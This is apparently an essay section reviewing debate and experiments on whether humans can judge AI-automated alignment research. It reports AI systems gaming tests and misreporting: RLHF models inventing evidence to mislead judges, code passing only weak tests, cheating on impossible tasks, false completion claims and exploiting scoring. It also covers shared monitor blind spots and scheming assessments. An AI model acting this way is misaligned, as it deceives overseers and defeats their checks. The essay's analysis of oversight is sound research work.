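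Christiano objected that the same argument would show that nearly all convincing work by people is bad, however good the judges are. Wentworth answered that people can partly trust the process that led to their own proposals, whereas an AI system's real reasoning may be very different from the reasoning it shows. Both have a point, but the counting argument leaves out how training works. Training starts from a model that has learned from human writing and makes small changes to it, rather than picking at random from everything that would impress a judge. The result therefore depends on whether changes that improve the work are easier to find than changes that fool the judge. Christiano guessed that fooling people is easier than doing good work when they judge quickly, but that good work rapidly becomes the easier option once they take their time and hear from well-informed critics.

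People also disagreed about which work counts as part of judging. One commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption method, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning how to recognize good encryption. Christiano thought there was "basically no question" that recognizing good encryption is easier than designing it. That is probably true for people who already know which attacks to look for. Alignment researchers are still working out what to look for, so that learning is part of the work Leike's plan requires.

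Leike joined the discussion and strongly agreed that people will eventually find it very difficult to tell good alignment proposals from ones that only look good. He wrote that ordinary RLHF would be enough for his plan if unaided people could be relied on never to accept a bad proposal, but he thought this was unlikely. Rejecting some good proposals matters less, because the system can produce more. He defended the weaker claim that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating alignment proposals than at producing them.

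### Experiments with trained models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure this effect on real people. The researchers used RLHF to train two small language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People then judged outputs from before and after the training. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

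The question-answering model was trained twice, once with a reward model for this task and once with a general one built from users' preferences between chatbots. The programming model was rewarded when its programs passed their two simplest tests. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their outputs more often and made more mistakes in judging them.

| Setting | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
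|---|---:|---:|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. They spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The question-answering model had become better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that failed the full set of tests but passed the few that people thought to write.

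However, the training had serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut passages off after 482 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), when the average passage had about 5,000. In about 86–88% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer from what was left. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model stopped gaining reward at the expense of accuracy.

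The critics blame the missing text for the original result, but their own experiments suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. When they kept the newer set-up and removed the text again, accuracy fell to near chance, but the model still didn't gain reward at the expense of accuracy. They also didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. The original researchers stood by their claim in a response published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They said they had deliberately withheld the text from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

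The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but better evidence of what happens when whoever assigns the reward can't see the information needed to check the answer. A model that can't earn reward by being right may learn to be convincing instead, and people with limited time may well believe it. Leike expects the same situation once tasks become too hard for people to judge alone.

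Later work has mostly tested whether an opposing AI system helps. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments that compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer. Judges were less accurate with a single adviser when that adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors occurred because advisers obscured the relevant evidence. These experiments assigned advisers a side to argue. In the 2025 exam experiments described earlier, people judged models that outperformed them, but nobody had trained those models to win the judges' approval.

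In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a judge, which was a weaker model rather than a person, accepted its answer. The stronger model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic as well, with a reward for persuading the judge that an answer was wrong, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers, and it didn't decline afterwards.

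The stability matters more than the two extra points, because without known answers people can't tell when accuracy has peaked and further training has begun to lower it. A method that keeps its accuracy at the peak is therefore much safer to use. An even weaker judge was fooled sooner, but letting the first player reply to the critic made up for this.

The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but kept the critic from explaining complicated objections properly. Kenton and colleagues think that fooling the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which a critic learned to win with spurious objections. Christiano's plan to have AI critics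 find flaws that people confirm therefore faces the same selection problem as the work the critics are meant to check. Without an answer key, which mathematics problems have and most alignment research doesn't, a critic that wins only where the judge is easily fooled is much harder to catch than one that wins every argument.

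## Can people judge alignment research done by AI?

In a 2024 post, Leike divided tasks into crisp and fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria that experts agree on. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and experts may disagree about them. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photo contains a bus, even if they can't say how. The difficult cases are what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically wrong and not merely noisy. Adding reviewers does little to correct systematic errors, and a system trained on the reviewers' verdicts will learn those errors.

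In *Alignment is not solved*, a post from January 2026, Leike called automated alignment research a hard fuzzy task. He conceded that his team at Anthropic hadn't made much progress on such tasks, even though its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. The team didn't really know why, but its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had correct answers don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques couldn't help much.

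He was nevertheless more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been, partly because he thought researchers could make much of the work measurable. For example, one AI system can try to provoke a model into misbehaving while another grades the transcript, which gives researchers a score to improve. Where no score exists, researchers could write a rubric, let AI agents optimize against it, and revise it until it is hard to game. If the agents are bad at choosing research questions, they can try many things, and people can pick the most interesting findings for the agents to replicate many times.

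Leike also argued that people will be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does, because alignment research is their own area of expertise. By contrast, he compared supervising a system whose actions people no longer understand to improving a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

Both arguments have gaps. Replication protects against flukes, but if an honesty test measures the wrong thing, repeating it will produce the same wrong result. And people who can read a paper can still miss what is wrong with it. The NeurIPS reviewers were experts reading human-level work in their own field, and one committee sometimes missed a serious problem that the other found.

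### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan much like Leike's, in which each generation of AI agents helps people judge whether the next generation is safe. The plan produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this assessment could be confidently wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it.

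Alignment is hard to measure directly because nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers have to use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer about the system they care about. Scientists have made judgements like this badly for long periods. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to abandon it. Physicists were able to correct their error through later work, but in alignment, people might discover an error only after they have deployed a misaligned AI. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin thinks that this lack of safe feedback could make alignment research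 harder to automate than research on making AI more capable.

Human researchers face this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI, because training on approval favors errors that get past reviewers. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save its test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal its purpose to the model being tested. That is easy to fix once someone notices, but models can also pick up on clues in a text that are too subtle for a reviewer to check. Finally, agents produce research faster than people do, so reviewers will be under pressure to hurry.

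The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents produce misleading work, but they count only errors that somebody caught, so they don't measure how much would get past a careful reviewer.

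### Ten papers with one assumption

Even if every paper is sound, people can misjudge the combined evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the system is scheming before anyone reads the papers. Each paper reports a test that an honest system always passes and a scheming system passes half the time. The system passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming system would manage this with probability

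$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10}=\tfrac{1}{1024}$$

and the chance that the system is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming system passes every test. The probability that a scheming system passes all ten becomes

$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times\tfrac{1}{1024}\approx 0.101$$

and the chance that the system is scheming is about 1 in 41. Someone who treats the papers as independent will therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of 100. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would hardly help, because the risk would never fall below about 2.4%. One good test of the theory itself would be worth more than all of them.

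A reviewer who checked the papers individually might not object to any of them, since each is correct if the theory is. So the premise could hold for individual papers but not for the safety assessment that people need. In this example, an AI assistant could point out the shared assumption and people could easily confirm it, but real dependencies can be less obvious. Agents that share training data may have the same blind spots, and human reviewers share blind spots too. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that recursive reward modeling or debate would solve this, because these methods break a question into smaller ones and have no good way to combine uncertain, correlated answers. People could instead base the assessment on a few key papers, but if an agent picks the papers, they have to trust its choice.

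A commenter on Leike's January post raised a similar worry about correlated errors. Leike agreed that this was a concern. He expected that people would keep evaluating the important results for some time and could adjust the agents' instructions to get around such errors. That reply is reasonable for errors that people notice, but it doesn't address the unnoticed errors that the argument is about.

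### Empirical and conceptual research

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, takes a position between these two in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, they must also judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. They can test an interpretation by making predictions and running more experiments, and they can often check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they can only think about an argument and discuss it.

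Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record in normal science but a weak one in conceptual research, where disagreements persist and are hard to resolve. He thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, so he is reasonably optimistic that people can judge it. He worries more about how well people can judge work such as identifying new threats, devising overall strategies and proposing alignment methods that nobody can test yet. One of his examples of this harder-to-judge work is the 2018 paper in which Leike proposed recursive reward modeling.

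Like Wentworth, he thinks that people have less reason to trust the process behind AI research than the process behind human research, so they have to rely more on checking the work itself. He suggests automating empirical research first, then using it to find out which kinds of AI improve people's judgement of conceptual work. He admits that this is difficult to test in fields where right answers are hard to find. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an automated alignment researcher without major conceptual advances. But like Bowkis and colleagues, he says that the case for trusting one is itself partly conceptual, since someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into a single estimate of risk.

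They disagree more about how cleanly the empirical work separates from the rest. Bowkis and colleagues note that an agent running an apparently crisp experiment still decides which behaviors to look for, how to build the test and how to present the results. When the commenter raised the same objection, Leike answered that most such decisions arguably don't matter much. That is probably true, but it is hard to know which ones do matter, and a reviewer can't recheck them all without losing much of the time that automation saved.

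### Nine agents and a hidden answer key

Two experiments in 2026 gave AI agents real alignment problems. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study from April with Leike among its authors, asked agents to find better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{strong model's score with the method}-\text{weak model's score}}{\text{strong model's score when trained on correct answers}-\text{weak model's score}}$$

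Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model would get 80% if trained on correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, so its PGR is 0.75. A method that leaves the strong model no better than the weak model has a PGR of 0.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. They worked 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and the agents shared findings and code. A separate server held the correct answers and returned a PGR for each submission.

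The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were partly optimizing against the test, and 0.97 probably overstates how well they did. They also exploited the scoring in ways the researchers had not foreseen, although the researchers caught and disqualified those entries. The methods' results on new problems are a better guide. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging code, which was still about double the human result. The second method the researchers tried on new problems scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

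Both models in the experiment were small. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They had tested only one method, in a fairly simple way, and suspected that a better implementation might do more. They also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

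The study offers some support for the premise. Wen and colleagues reported spending "far less time" understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them. But they didn't time either task, and they already knew from the server which methods had worked. Understanding why a successful method works is much easier than picking it out from several plausible ones.

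The researchers would probably have done badly at the second task, since the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. If the researchers had chosen what to pursue by reading proposals, they might have thrown out some of the best ideas. Leike's plan has this weakness because it would have people rate research suggestions before the results are in.

Anthropic also wrote that evaluation could replace generation as the bottleneck in alignment research. This is compatible with the premise that evaluation is easier, because once agents can produce research for $22 an hour, human judgement can be scarce even if judging research takes a tenth of the effort of producing it.

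The company hopes to use better weak-to-strong methods to train agents to evaluate fuzzier things, such as how well a research project is scoped. But calculating a PGR requires correct answers, both to score the models and to train the one that sets the upper limit. If those answers come from experts whose judgements are systematically wrong, a method could get a PGR close to 1 by reproducing their mistakes.

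### Ten measurable failures

In August, Chen and colleagues tried a wider range of problems. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false belief. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They tested their methods on small open models, with about 30 minutes of training on one chip for each method. Each method's score came from three to five benchmarks, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

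They also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases, and the gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimized against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. Leike suggests writing a rubric for unmeasured research, and optimizing against that rubric would probably lead to the same problem.

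For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas before submitting them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the top score from that many inflates the result. If all 150 methods were equally good and the measurement error had a standard deviation of two points, the winner would look about five points better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest between people and AI.

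In a fairer comparison, 30 groups of agents started from a human idea and another 30 chose their own direction. The two sets performed about equally well, so agents may not need experienced people to tell them where to start on problems with good benchmarks.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This result is more impressive than April's production test, but Sonnet 5 had optimized against that audit, which covered only the ten failures.

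People judged very little of this research directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner say they chose these problems partly because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. "Objective" slightly overstates it, since AI models grade some of the benchmarks. People still had to choose and validate the benchmarks, so human judgement mattered most before the agents started work.

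The agents produced 1,601 methods, far too many for people to inspect by rerunning them. To keep the work readable, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results. One AI monitor checked the code against the rules, and another compared it with the paper. A later review flagged 2.4% of the methods for cheating, none of which became a reported result. The agents, the monitor that enforced the rules and the final reviewer of suspected cheating all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they might all have missed the same tricks.

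Neither experiment tests whether people can judge alignment research when no answer key exists. The results are encouraging for the part of the plan that relies on measurement, though they may not represent all of the work even there. The LessWrong forum post *benchmarking real work* argues that benchmarks overestimate what AI can do because they favor tasks where a model can keep improving a score. Its evidence that models do worse on manually graded tasks is anecdotal, but both 2026 studies chose problems where a model can keep improving a score.

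### Testing the judges

A direct test needs research that is hard to judge but has a known answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources. One is work that experts can judge reliably but non-experts can't. The non-experts act as supervisors, and the experts' verdicts show whether AI help made the non-experts more accurate. The other is research that people finished after a model's training cutoff, so the result is known but the model can't have memorized it.

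With either source, one team could instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This extends Leike's idea of planting flaws in a single answer, and it would show which errors each review method catches and which it misses. To imitate the ten-paper problem, the hidden errors should include an assumption that many of the papers share. Researchers could also ask agents to forecast sets of related events, where treating the events as independent gives badly wrong probabilities.

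Bowkis and colleagues also propose having non-experts work with agents on research problems that others have already solved. Varying who does what, and how the team reviews its work, would show which arrangements most often lead to the right result. Another proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. The researchers would score these studies by how well a different agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the original research. That would make the reading manageable, but if the original conclusions are wrong, new studies with a perfect score would reproduce the error.

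Comparing non-experts with experts works only where the experts are right, so it can't reveal mistakes that the whole field makes. Results from finished research can reveal such mistakes, because experiments sometimes contradict what nearly every expert expected. Researchers could show alignment experts the plans for these experiments and count how often they predict the results correctly, with and without AI assistance. That would test the judgement Leike's plan needs most, at least for questions that an experiment can safely settle.
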